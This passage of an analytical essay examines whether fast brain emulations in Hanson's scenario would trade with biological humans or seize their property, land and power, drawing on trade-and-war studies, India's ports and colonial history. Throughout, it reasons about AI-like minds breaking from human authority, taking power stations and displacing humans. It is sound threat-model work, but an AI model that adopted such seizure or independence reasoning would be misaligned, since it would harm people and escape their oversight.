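Grace (2023) objects that trade can provide some things that force can't. She estimates that a million ants could clean a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, a service nobody could get by robbing them. She thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them, whereas AI could communicate with us. Even people with no useful skills can sell their cooperation. If evicting a village by force would cost $10 million, emulations would do better to pay the villagers $9 million to leave. However, Grace expects AI to eventually do everything humans can.

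Emulations that cared only about their own wealth would leave biological humans' property alone if

yearly gains from trade + yearly cost of seizure > yearly yield of the seized property

The cost of seizure includes fighting, damage and lost trust. To turn a one-off cost into a yearly one, count the income that the same money would have earned. Suppose biological humans own land, power stations and data centres worth $800 billion, and investments return 5 per cent a year. The other figures are also invented:

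| Per year | Humans maintain the machines | Robots maintain the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from trade | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost of seizure | $20 billion (5% of $400 billion) | $5 billion (5% of $100 billion) |
| Yield of the property | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Better choice for emulations | Trade (70 > 40) | Seize (7 < 40) |

Fast growth could reverse the first result. If investments doubled every month, property worth $800 billion would earn another $800 billion in a month, and the $400 billion spent on seizing it would otherwise have earned $400 billion. A month's trade would still be worth only about $4 billion, so seizure would be profitable. Trade would keep its importance if it also doubled every month, but biological humans can't double their work that often.

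The test treats emulations as one decision-maker, although organizing a seizure would be hard. The economic damage may also be easy to underestimate. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the rest of America doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American elsewhere. The other 49 states could change the law to allow it, but if seizures became normal, people would stop working and investing, and there would be little left to buy. Each robber would also fear being robbed next.

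Great wealth might not make emulations less willing to take what humans have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, notes that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He argues that a superintelligence would not give up even that, just as a man with $170 billion doesn't give $77 to anyone who wants it. Emulations of kind people might be more generous, but in the year or two that Hanson describes, they would be competing for land and power on Earth, where biological humans' share would be much larger than a billionth.

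### Hindus and Muslims in India's old ports

Trade has sometimes helped to protect a minority for centuries. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, compared South Asian towns that had traded overseas before the eighteenth century with other towns. Between 1850 and 1950, the old ports had about one-fifth as many Hindu–Muslim riots as similar towns. About 10 per cent of the ports had any riots, compared with about 40 per cent of other towns. Between 1950 and 1995, the ports were still about half as prone to riots, although Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the trade by about 1700.

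Muslim merchants might have settled in towns that were already peaceful. To test this, Jha used natural harbours. Medieval ships needed shelter from storms, and 81 per cent of the old ports were near an inlet, but an inlet is unlikely to make people tolerant by itself. Towns that became ports because of their harbours showed a similar reduction in violence. Ports that later silted up and lost their shipping also stayed peaceful, while modern ports were no more peaceful than other towns, so continuing trade doesn't explain the difference. The old ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, and both usually go with more rioting. But there were only 59 old ports. Riots in obscure towns also often went unrecorded, so Jha's main comparison uses 248 towns with better records.

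Jha thinks trade kept the peace between Hindus and Muslims because each group offered something the other didn't. Muslims had privileged access to the huge textile market around the pilgrimage to Mecca, and Hindus needed them to reach it. In Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from the port of Surat, Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons. Riots there in 2002 lasted 24 days and killed more than 324 people, while Surat had a reputation as an "oasis of peace". In Hanson's scenario, emulations and biological humans would be more like Ahmadabad's craftsmen, since they would compete for the same jobs until biological humans had to retire.

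The Muslims' advantage was also hard to copy or steal. Hindus could not seize a network of contacts, and the market at Mecca was too big to reproduce. They could copy overland trade by taking over one short stretch of a route at a time, and towns on those routes were not as peaceful as the ports. Emulations, by contrast, could copy almost any human service. If they relied on biological engineers to run a power station, they could persuade one engineer to be scanned and give the copies robot bodies. Biological humans would then be left mainly with land and shares, which are easy to seize.

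Hindus also shared in the profits. Any Muslim could join the pilgrimage trade, so competition kept prices down. Muslim merchants also paid for wells and even Hindu temples. Jha contrasts them with the Chinese in Indonesia and the South Asians in East Africa, whose trades were harder for outsiders to enter and who often became targets. Biological humans might be equally unpopular if they owned the land under the emulations' cities and raised the rent whenever the population doubled. They could share the gains by selling some of the land or accepting a tax on it.

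Rocking Our Priors' *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict* adds that the more vulnerable group needs to be able to leave or stop producing. An emulation could leave a hostile country by sending its file abroad, if someone there would run it. Biological humans would have to move physically and leave their land behind, and they would gain nothing by striking once emulations no longer needed their work. In this respect, trade would protect emulations from biological humans better than it would protect biological humans from emulations.

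Peace in the ports outlasted its original cause because, in Jha's view, centuries of trade had created lasting organizations and habits. Emulations might develop similar habits. But Muslims dominated the trade for close to a thousand years, and emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that much time in one calendar year. Biological humans would have only that year to build joint businesses and friendships with emulations.

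### Trade and war between countries

If emulations governed themselves, their relations with biological humans might be more like those between neighbouring countries. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008), a study of military conflicts from 1950 to 2000, ranging from shows of force to wars, found that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade a lot with each other. They are more likely to fight if they trade a lot with other countries, because each then depends less on the other.

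The effect was largest for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. By their estimate, the growth of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the average chance of conflict between two such countries from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent a year. The chance in 2000 would have been 3.41 per cent if trade with the rest of the world had stayed at its 1970 level, and 4.81 per cent if trade between the two countries had stayed at its 1970 level instead. The evidence that trade with the rest of the world raises the risk was stronger than the evidence that direct trade lowers it.

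Emulations would mostly trade with one another. Suppose emulations at first earn half their income from trade with biological humans, and this amount stays constant while their total income doubles every month. After a year, that trade would provide about 0.01 per cent of their income.

Biological humans would remain much more dependent on emulations than emulations would be on them, and this dependence could keep the peace at biological humans' expense. In Fearon's bargaining model, lost trade adds to the cost of war. In the earlier example, biological humans would have conceded up to 40 per cent of the world's computing hardware to avoid fighting. If war would also lose them trade worth another 30 per cent, they would concede up to 70 per cent. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. In their model, the trade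 that a war would destroy affects both the risk of war and the concessions that countries make to prevent it.

Expectations about future trade may matter more than current trade. Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence makes leaders peaceful while they expect trade to continue, but can make them aggressive when they expect to lose it. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the Americans cut it off. A threat to cut off emulations' electricity could similarly provoke them to seize the power stations. And if emulations expected robots to replace biological workers soon, they might see little future in trading with those workers, even while still depending on them.

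The usual counter-example to the idea that trade brings peace is 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war although they were major trading partners. Copeland attributes this to German leaders' fear of losing access to markets and raw materials. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend the peaceful effect of trade in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012). They argue that closely connected powers had settled several earlier crises, and that the war began among less connected countries, such as Austria-Hungary and Serbia, before alliances drew in the others. If they are right, trade between biological humans and most emulations might not be enough to prevent war. A clan with no biological customers could start one, and its allies might join in even though they would lose their own biological customers.

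### What biological humans could still supply

At first, emulations would need biological humans to repair power lines, replace cooling pumps and build data centres. If they started with enough robots to do 1 per cent of this work, and the number of robots doubled every month, they would have enough to do all of it in less than seven months. Until then, a strike by human workers could do great damage, so this would be the best time for biological humans to bargain for lasting protections.

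They might have much longer than seven months. In his 2016 rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan puts the chance that emulations would make the world economy double every month at about one in a million, because faster growth runs into more bottlenecks, such as planning rules and scarce resources. A reader replied in a comment under another Econlib post that supporting an emulation takes only hardware, electricity and connected land, which could plausibly double that fast. If Caplan is right about growth, emulations could need biological workers for years, and that need might itself be one of the bottlenecks.

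Biological humans could keep their capital for the whole era if the law protected it. Caplan isn't worried by owners who do no work, and compares them to General Motors' majority shareholders, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars. But emulations, unlike General Motors' workers, might eventually run the courts and the army too. Investors would have some protection while emulations hoped to borrow more from them. Once emulations had enough hardware to finance their own growth, perhaps within months, they would no longer need investors, and any data centres they seized would work as well as before.

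Biological humans could also supply legal consent. They would initially control most courts and land registries, so emulations would want their signatures on land sales and building permits. Emulations would also need permission to scan people, though one scan could supply any number of copies. This advantage might last only a few months if emulations set up their own courts. An emulated judge running at 1,000 times human speed would take less than nine hours to decide a case that took a biological judge a year. But if the emulated courts still required biological owners' consent, that consent could keep its value throughout the emulation era.

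Emulations might value biological humans as a source of political legitimacy even after they no longer needed human labour. Emulations who remembered being citizens might want a government that biological humans recognized, and rival clans might compete for that recognition. For most of the time between 1192 and 1868, shoguns ruled Japan in the name of emperors who had little power. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those 676 years in about eight months. But conferring legitimacy didn't keep the emperors rich. Go-Kashiwabara, who came to the throne in 1500, waited 21 years for his enthronement ceremony because the court couldn't afford it.

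## Colonies, settlers and the peoples they displaced

Britain and its American colonies shared a language, a legal tradition, a king and extensive trade, but they still went to war. In March 1775 the politician Edmund Burke said in his *Speech to Parliament on Reconciliation with the American Colonies* that yearly British exports to the colonies had grown from about £570,000 in 1704 to £6 million in 1772, more than a third of all British exports. His figures include the West Indies and the African slave trade. Fighting began four weeks after the speech. Emulations would have similar ties to biological humans and might break them for similar reasons.

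### Four separations

Settlers have left their mother countries in very different ways:

| | Main cause | When it happened | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen Colonies | Taxes set by a Parliament in which colonists had no seats | 1776, 169 years after the first lasting English settlement | Eight years of war; about 25,000 or more American soldiers died |
| Spanish America | Collapse of the Spanish monarchy, then unequal representation | From 1810, about 300 years after the conquest | Some 15 years of war, much of it civil war; probably hundreds of thousands of deaths |
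| Rhodesia | Britain's demand for progress towards majority rule | 1965, 75 years after white settlers arrived | No war with Britain; about 20,000 or more died in a war with African nationalists |
| Canada and Australia | Colonists' wish to govern themselves | In stages, from the 1840s to the 1980s | A few hundred deaths in Canadian rebellions in 1837–38, and very few in Australia |

Rhodesia's white settlers broke away from Britain to avoid sharing power. According to The National Archives, 224,000 whites lived there in 1965 among more than four million Africans, and the voting rules gave them control of 50 of the 65 seats in parliament. Britain would not grant independence on those terms, so the prime minister, Ian Smith, declared it without permission. In his address, part of which appears in Fordham University's *1965Rhodesia UDI*, he insisted that Rhodesians were still "second to none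 in our loyalty to the Queen" and called the decision a refusal to sell their birthright. Britain ruled out force, other countries ignored its sanctions, and a guerrilla war went on until the two sides reached a settlement in 1979.

Emulations could be on either side of a dispute like this. The first few thousand might declare independence because they didn't want eight billion biological humans to make their laws. Later, if a trillion emulations had to share 1,000 votes, biological humans would be the small minority holding on to power.

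Canada's separation was so gradual that it is hard to date. After the rebellions, Lord Durham advised the British government in 1839 to let colonists run their own internal affairs. By 1848 Nova Scotia and the Province of Canada had governments that answered to elected assemblies, and most of the Australian colonies followed in the 1850s. Britain kept control of foreign policy for decades and gave up its last formal powers over Canada in 1982 and over Australia in 1986. Canadians also had reasons to stay, since many were descended from Loyalists who had fled the American Revolution, and they wanted British protection from the United States.

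These cases are not enough to estimate how likely a war between emulations and biological humans would be. Even if they were a random sample, three wars out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The cases also influenced one another. Smith's declaration imitated the American one, Venezuela's first constitution borrowed heavily from that of the United States, and Britain gave way in Canada partly because it had already lost the Thirteen Colonies. But a single case can disprove a claim that something never happens. The American Revolution shows that people with a common language, law and ancestry can fight each other, and Canada shows that settlers can become independent without a major war.

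### How colonists came to see themselves as a people

Benedict Anderson argues in *Imagined Communities* that people of Spanish descent in the Americas came to regard Spain as a foreign enemy partly because they couldn't get the best jobs. In 1800 fewer than 5 per cent of the 3.2 million whites in Spanish America came from Spain. The rest were creoles, born in the colonies, but only 4 of the 170 viceroys before 1813 came from this group. A Spanish official might serve in Cartagena and Lima and finish his career in Madrid, whereas a Mexican creole usually spent his whole career in Mexico. There he met other officials who were stuck for the same reason, and they came to feel that they belonged together. These limits applied even to a creole who spoke, prayed and behaved like a Spaniard, or whose father had arrived from Spain only a week before he was born.

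Newspapers gave many more people a similar feeling. Early colonial papers printed shipping times, prices, official appointments and the marriages of the rich, so readers in Caracas came to think of the ships, bishops and brides they read about as their own. Spanish officials living on the same street avoided reading these papers. Anderson is explaining why the rebels thought of themselves as Mexicans or Venezuelans. He doesn't claim that any of this caused the revolts, which owed a great deal to economic interests and new political ideas.

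An emulated judge legally restricted to emulations' cases would be in much the same position as the creole official. She would think just like her biological colleagues but spend her career among other emulations with the same complaint. Emulations would also have their own news, and few biological humans would keep up with it because each calendar day could bring years' worth.

Anthony McFarlane (1998), in *Identity, Enlightenment and Political Dissent in Late Colonial Spanish America*, finds Anderson's account too simple. Creoles had felt different from European Spaniards since the sixteenth century, but most identified more with a town than with a territory as large as Mexico, and they saw no conflict between this and loyalty to the king. They stayed loyal during a disputed succession in the early eighteenth century, when they could easily have rebelled. Even after 1804, when Spain was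 visibly weakening and they had plenty to complain about, they showed little sign of revolt. When Napoleon seized the Spanish throne in 1808, creoles at first rallied to Spain and eagerly elected deputies to the government resisting him, but it gave America only nine seats against about 36 for Spain. From 1810 they began to set up their own governments.

If McFarlane is right, emulations could have a strong identity and many grievances for a long time without rebelling. The danger might come when biological governments faced an unrelated crisis. A month without a working biological government would last a lifetime for fast emulations, and they would have to govern themselves.

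Spanish American cities that had thrown off Spanish rule refused to obey the new capitals and fought one another, and Spain had recovered most of its territory by 1816. The empire eventually broke up into 18 states. Anderson attributes the breakup partly to slow communication, because Mexicans who heard about events in Buenos Aires months later saw them as similar to their own affairs rather than part of them. A message between emulated cities 10,000 kilometres apart would take about 0.05 seconds through optical fibre, or 50 subjective seconds for emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans. That is too slow for conversation but fast enough for a shared newspaper, so emulations might find it easier than the creoles did to form a single nation.

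### Why Parliament offered no seats

Some people at the time proposed giving the American colonists seats in Parliament as a compromise. Galiani and Torrens (2019), in *Why not taxation and representation?*, argue that the landowners who controlled British politics feared that American members might side with reformers in Britain who wanted to weaken the landowners' power. The Americans couldn't bind themselves not to do this, so the two sides had a commitment problem like those Fearon describes.

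On this account, the British government refused for a reason other than dislike of Americans, and a biological government could refuse emulations the vote for the same reason. Suppose two parties each have about half of the biological vote, and most emulations prefer the opposition. The governing party would want to deny emulations the vote even if the country as a whole would gain from a settlement.

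An otherwise generous majority can also deny people rights because it fears being outvoted. When a Spanish parliament met at Cádiz in 1810, its European members refused full political rights to people of African descent in the colonies, partly to keep the colonies from outvoting Spain. They were mistaken about how many people lived there. Biological politicians would have better reasons to fear being outvoted, because anyone with enough hardware could create new emulated voters.

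Adam Smith, who did favour American seats in Parliament, wanted to allocate them according to the taxes each side paid. He expected that in little more than a century America would pay more than Britain and the empire's capital would move across the ocean. With emulations, a similar shift could take months. If they began with 1 per cent of the world's output and doubled their output every three weeks, while biological humans' output stayed constant, they would produce more than half of the total after about 20 weeks.

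Burke thought the American colonies were too far away to be usefully represented in Parliament. He wanted Parliament to let the colonial assemblies decide their own taxes, as they had done before. Parliament voted his plan down, but some seventy years later Canada got a similar arrangement, with control of its own affairs and no seats in London. A biological government could likewise let emulations run their own courts and taxes without letting them outvote biological humans. But emulations and biological humans would share a power grid, which Britain and Canada never had to do, and somebody would have to decide who controlled it.

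### Governing across a delay

Burke also thought that distance weakened any government, because "seas roll and months pass between the order and the execution". News of the Boston Massacre, in which British soldiers shot into a crowd on 5 March 1770, reached London on 22 April, according to Boston 1775's *When Did London Learn of the Boston Massacre?* (2014). Ministers met the next day. The voyage back usually took about two months because of the prevailing winds, so an official in London might wait four months for a reply to a dispatch, according to *Atlantic Crossing*.

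A biological government would seem about as distant to fast emulations. At a speed-up of 1,000, an hour's cabinet meeting would cost them about 42 subjective days, almost exactly the six weeks or so that a message took to cross the Atlantic. The table converts other delays at the same rate:

| Event | How long it took | Calendar time that would feel as long to an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| News of the Boston Massacre reaches London | 47 days | 68 minutes |
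| London gets a reply to a dispatch | 4 months | 3 hours |
| From the first battle to the Declaration of Independence | 442 days | 11 hours |
| From the first battle to the peace treaty | 8.4 years | 3 days |

A biological government would have to settle each question within a few hours to seem as responsive as George III's government. A law that took six months to pass would take 500 subjective years for emulations. Emulations could decide to separate in the morning, then adopt a constitution and hold several elections by evening.

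The ocean slowed both sides equally, but only emulations would notice the delay in exchanges with humans. They could also get their version of events out first. *Communication Time*, by Harold Selesky, describes how the colonists did this after the first battle of the American Revolutionary War. The British commander sent his report on a ship that took 50 days. The Massachusetts leaders sent theirs four days later on a ship without cargo, and it arrived twelve days before his. Selesky adds that when events moved fast, new orders from London could reach a general before the orders they replaced.

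Slow communication alone doesn't cause rebellion. Sydney was several months' sail from London, much farther than Boston, yet Australia separated peacefully. Rhodesia's leaders could telephone London, and Ian Smith flew there a month before he declared independence. Slow messages matter because they force a government to leave most decisions to people in the colony. Settlers get used to making those decisions and resent it when the government tries to take them back, as Britain did when it began to tax the Americans directly in the 1760s.

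Biological humans could appoint trusted emulations to govern in their name, as Spain appointed viceroys. Spain limited how long viceroys served and chose mostly men born in Spain, so that they would have few ties to the colonies. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a biological human would experience a five-year term in about 44 hours. Biological humans would have to replace their governors, or restart them from saved states, about every two days to keep them equally detached.

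### Mother country or indigenous people

If biological humans were like a mother country, they could lose their authority over emulations but keep their lives and most of their property. The United States never tried to conquer Britain. The new Spanish American republics never invaded Spain, and their independence deprived few Spaniards at home of anything they needed to live. Age of Revolution's *Spanish American wars of independence (1808-1833)* gives 1836 as the year when Spain renounced its claims and began to sign treaties with its former colonies.

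Settlers probably left their homelands alone mainly because an ocean was in the way, their navies were weak, and there was plenty of land nearby to take from the people already living there. Biological humans would be in the position of those people if emulations wanted the sites and power stations that humans used.

In real colonies, the mother country was a different group from the indigenous people and sometimes protected them. In 1763 Britain closed the land west of the Appalachian mountains to settlers. The order was an obstacle, though many ignored it and George Washington told his agents to buy land there in secret. Anderson describes how planters in Venezuela resisted a 1789 Spanish law limiting what they could do to their slaves, and had it suspended in 1794. Most American Indians who took sides in the War of Independence chose Britain, and in South America Spain held on for years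 in some places because slaves or Indians supported it. Independence removed the imperfect protection these groups had received from the mother country.

Canada and Australia are less reassuring examples, because their separation from Britain was peaceful only for Britain and the settlers. Britain handed control of land to colonial governments elected by the settlers. In Queensland, which governed itself from 1859, settlers and police kept killing Aboriginal people for decades.

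Biological humans would be both the mother country and the earlier occupants, so they would lose their protector as soon as they lost authority over the emulations. Some other power, such as a friendly clan of emulations or an AI built for the purpose, would then have to restrain any emulations that wanted their land.

Whether emulations wanted biological humans' work would matter too. The historian Eric Foner notes that the English in North America, unlike the Spanish and French, were not mainly interested in Indians' labour or trade, and that they displaced Indians far more thoroughly than any other European empire did. Being useful didn't make indigenous people safe in Spanish America, where conquerors forced many of them to work, but about 13.7 million still lived there in 1800. Hanson expects biological humans to have no jobs in the emulations' economy, so the English colonies are the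 closer comparison.

Emulations might not want much land at first, since Hanson expects them to crowd into a few cities. But fast growth could change this abruptly. Suppose emulations use 100 gigawatts of electricity and get all of it from solar farms that average 10 watts per square metre. The farms would cover 10,000 square kilometres, about the area of Lebanon. If the demand for electricity doubled every month, the farms would need all the land on Earth in about 14 months, and would take half of it in the last month. Nuclear power, solar farms at sea or slower growth would all postpone this.

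### How land changed hands in North America

By 1900 whites owned nearly all the land in the United States. Stuart Banner, in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), argues that neither consent nor force alone explains this. Settlers made the legal rules, and the rules got worse for Indians as the settlers grew stronger.

Oberly (2006), a review of Banner's book, summarises the legal changes. Until 1763 English law treated Indians as full owners who could sell their land to anyone. From then until about the War of 1812, only a tribe as a whole could sell, and only to the Crown or, later, the United States. In 1823 the Supreme Court confirmed that Indians had only a right to occupy their land. Banner thinks the restriction on buyers did great harm, partly because private landowners who got their titles from the government no longer had any reason to care whether Indians' titles were valid.

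According to Foner (2006), settlers bought land because they were at first too weak to seize it and because the English and French were competing for Indian allies. Indians sold because they wanted manufactured goods and because epidemics had killed so many of them that the survivors often had more land than they could use. American independence weakened the Indians' position, because the new governments answered to voters who wanted land, and the federal government expected to earn much of its income by reselling it. The federal government first claimed that it could take Indian land without payment, but this led to expensive wars, and by the 1790s it was buying land again.

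Banner says that whites acquired much more Indian land by purchase than by conquest, but gives no figures. Foner thinks Banner makes the process sound too peaceful. Many of the purchases followed military defeats. In 1794 an American army beat an alliance of Indian peoples at Fallen Timbers, and a treaty the next year transferred most of what is now Ohio to the United States for a fee. A historian could count that transfer as a purchase or as a conquest.

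Biological humans might similarly sign away their land in contracts that looked fair. They would find it easier to refuse if several rival clans were bidding than if only one emulated government could lawfully buy. The law might also gradually change from protecting their ownership to letting them stay only until someone needed the site. In North America, this change took 216 years from the first lasting English settlement. Emulated minds running 1,000 times faster than biological humans would experience that much time in 79 calendar days.

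### The near-destruction of California's Indians

Foner puts the Indian population within the present borders of the United States at several million when Europeans arrived and 250,000 in 1900. It had recovered to four million by 2000. European diseases caused much of the decline, but their effects are hard to separate from those of war, hunger and forced removal over such a long period. California is a clearer case because so much happened there within one lifetime.

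Perhaps 310,000 Indians lived in California before the Spanish began to settle it in 1769. By 1846 about 150,000 remained. Disease had probably killed more Indians than anything else, especially in the crowded Spanish missions. Then the United States took California from Mexico, and prospectors found gold in 1848. The non-Indian population grew from about 14,000 that year to 380,000 in 1860. Federal officials signed 18 treaties that promised the Indians more than seven million acres of reserved land, but the Senate rejected them in 1852. The state let settlers force Indians to work for them, and it paid for armed expeditions against Indian communities.

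By 1873 about 30,000 California Indians were left. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates in *An American Genocide* (2016) that settlers, soldiers and militias killed between 9,492 and 16,094 of them from 1846 to 1873, or 8 to 13 per cent of the fall in population over those years. Many killings probably went unrecorded. Disease, starvation, forced labour and a collapse in births explain most of the rest. Settlers contributed to these too, because people driven from their land went hungry and caught diseases more easily.

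Emulations would not bring unfamiliar germs, so biological humans would be spared the epidemics that weakened indigenous peoples before most of them had met a settler. Biological humans could still go hungry if emulations outbid them for land and energy or seized these resources. Most of the indigenous people who died in California did not die in massacres, so biological humans could be in great danger even if hardly any emulation wanted to kill them.

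### Where emulations would differ from settlers

Biological humans would begin in a much stronger position than any indigenous people did. They would write the first laws about emulations, whereas American Indians had no say in the laws under which they lost their land. Biological humans would also own the computers, the power stations and nearly everything else, so they could switch emulations off, a power no indigenous people had over settlers. That control could itself start a conflict. Emulations would depend on biological humans at first, much as the first English colonists in Virginia depended on others for food. The colonists could support themselves within a few decades. Emulations would become independent only when they controlled their own electricity and could build and repair their own machines.

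Emulations would probably find it harder to separate than colonies did, because no ocean would lie between them and biological humans. Britain could lose the Thirteen Colonies without becoming easier to invade, but if emulations in a data centre outside Dublin declared independence, Ireland would have a foreign state on its power grid. Living close together would also make contact easier. Most settlers never saw their parents again, but an emulation that slowed down could talk to its biological family any day.

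Emulations would also remember being biological. An emulation copied from an adult is therefore more like a first-generation immigrant than like Anderson's creoles, who were born in the Americas and in many cases never saw Spain. Such memories may encourage loyalty, and recent immigrants from Britain do seem to have been more likely than other American colonists to side with the king. But fewer than half of white Rhodesians in the 1960s had been born in Rhodesia, and Smith had flown for the Royal Air Force. José de San Martín moved to Spain as a small boy, stayed for 27 years and fought for it against Napoleon. He then returned to South America and led the armies that freed Chile and much of Peru from Spain.
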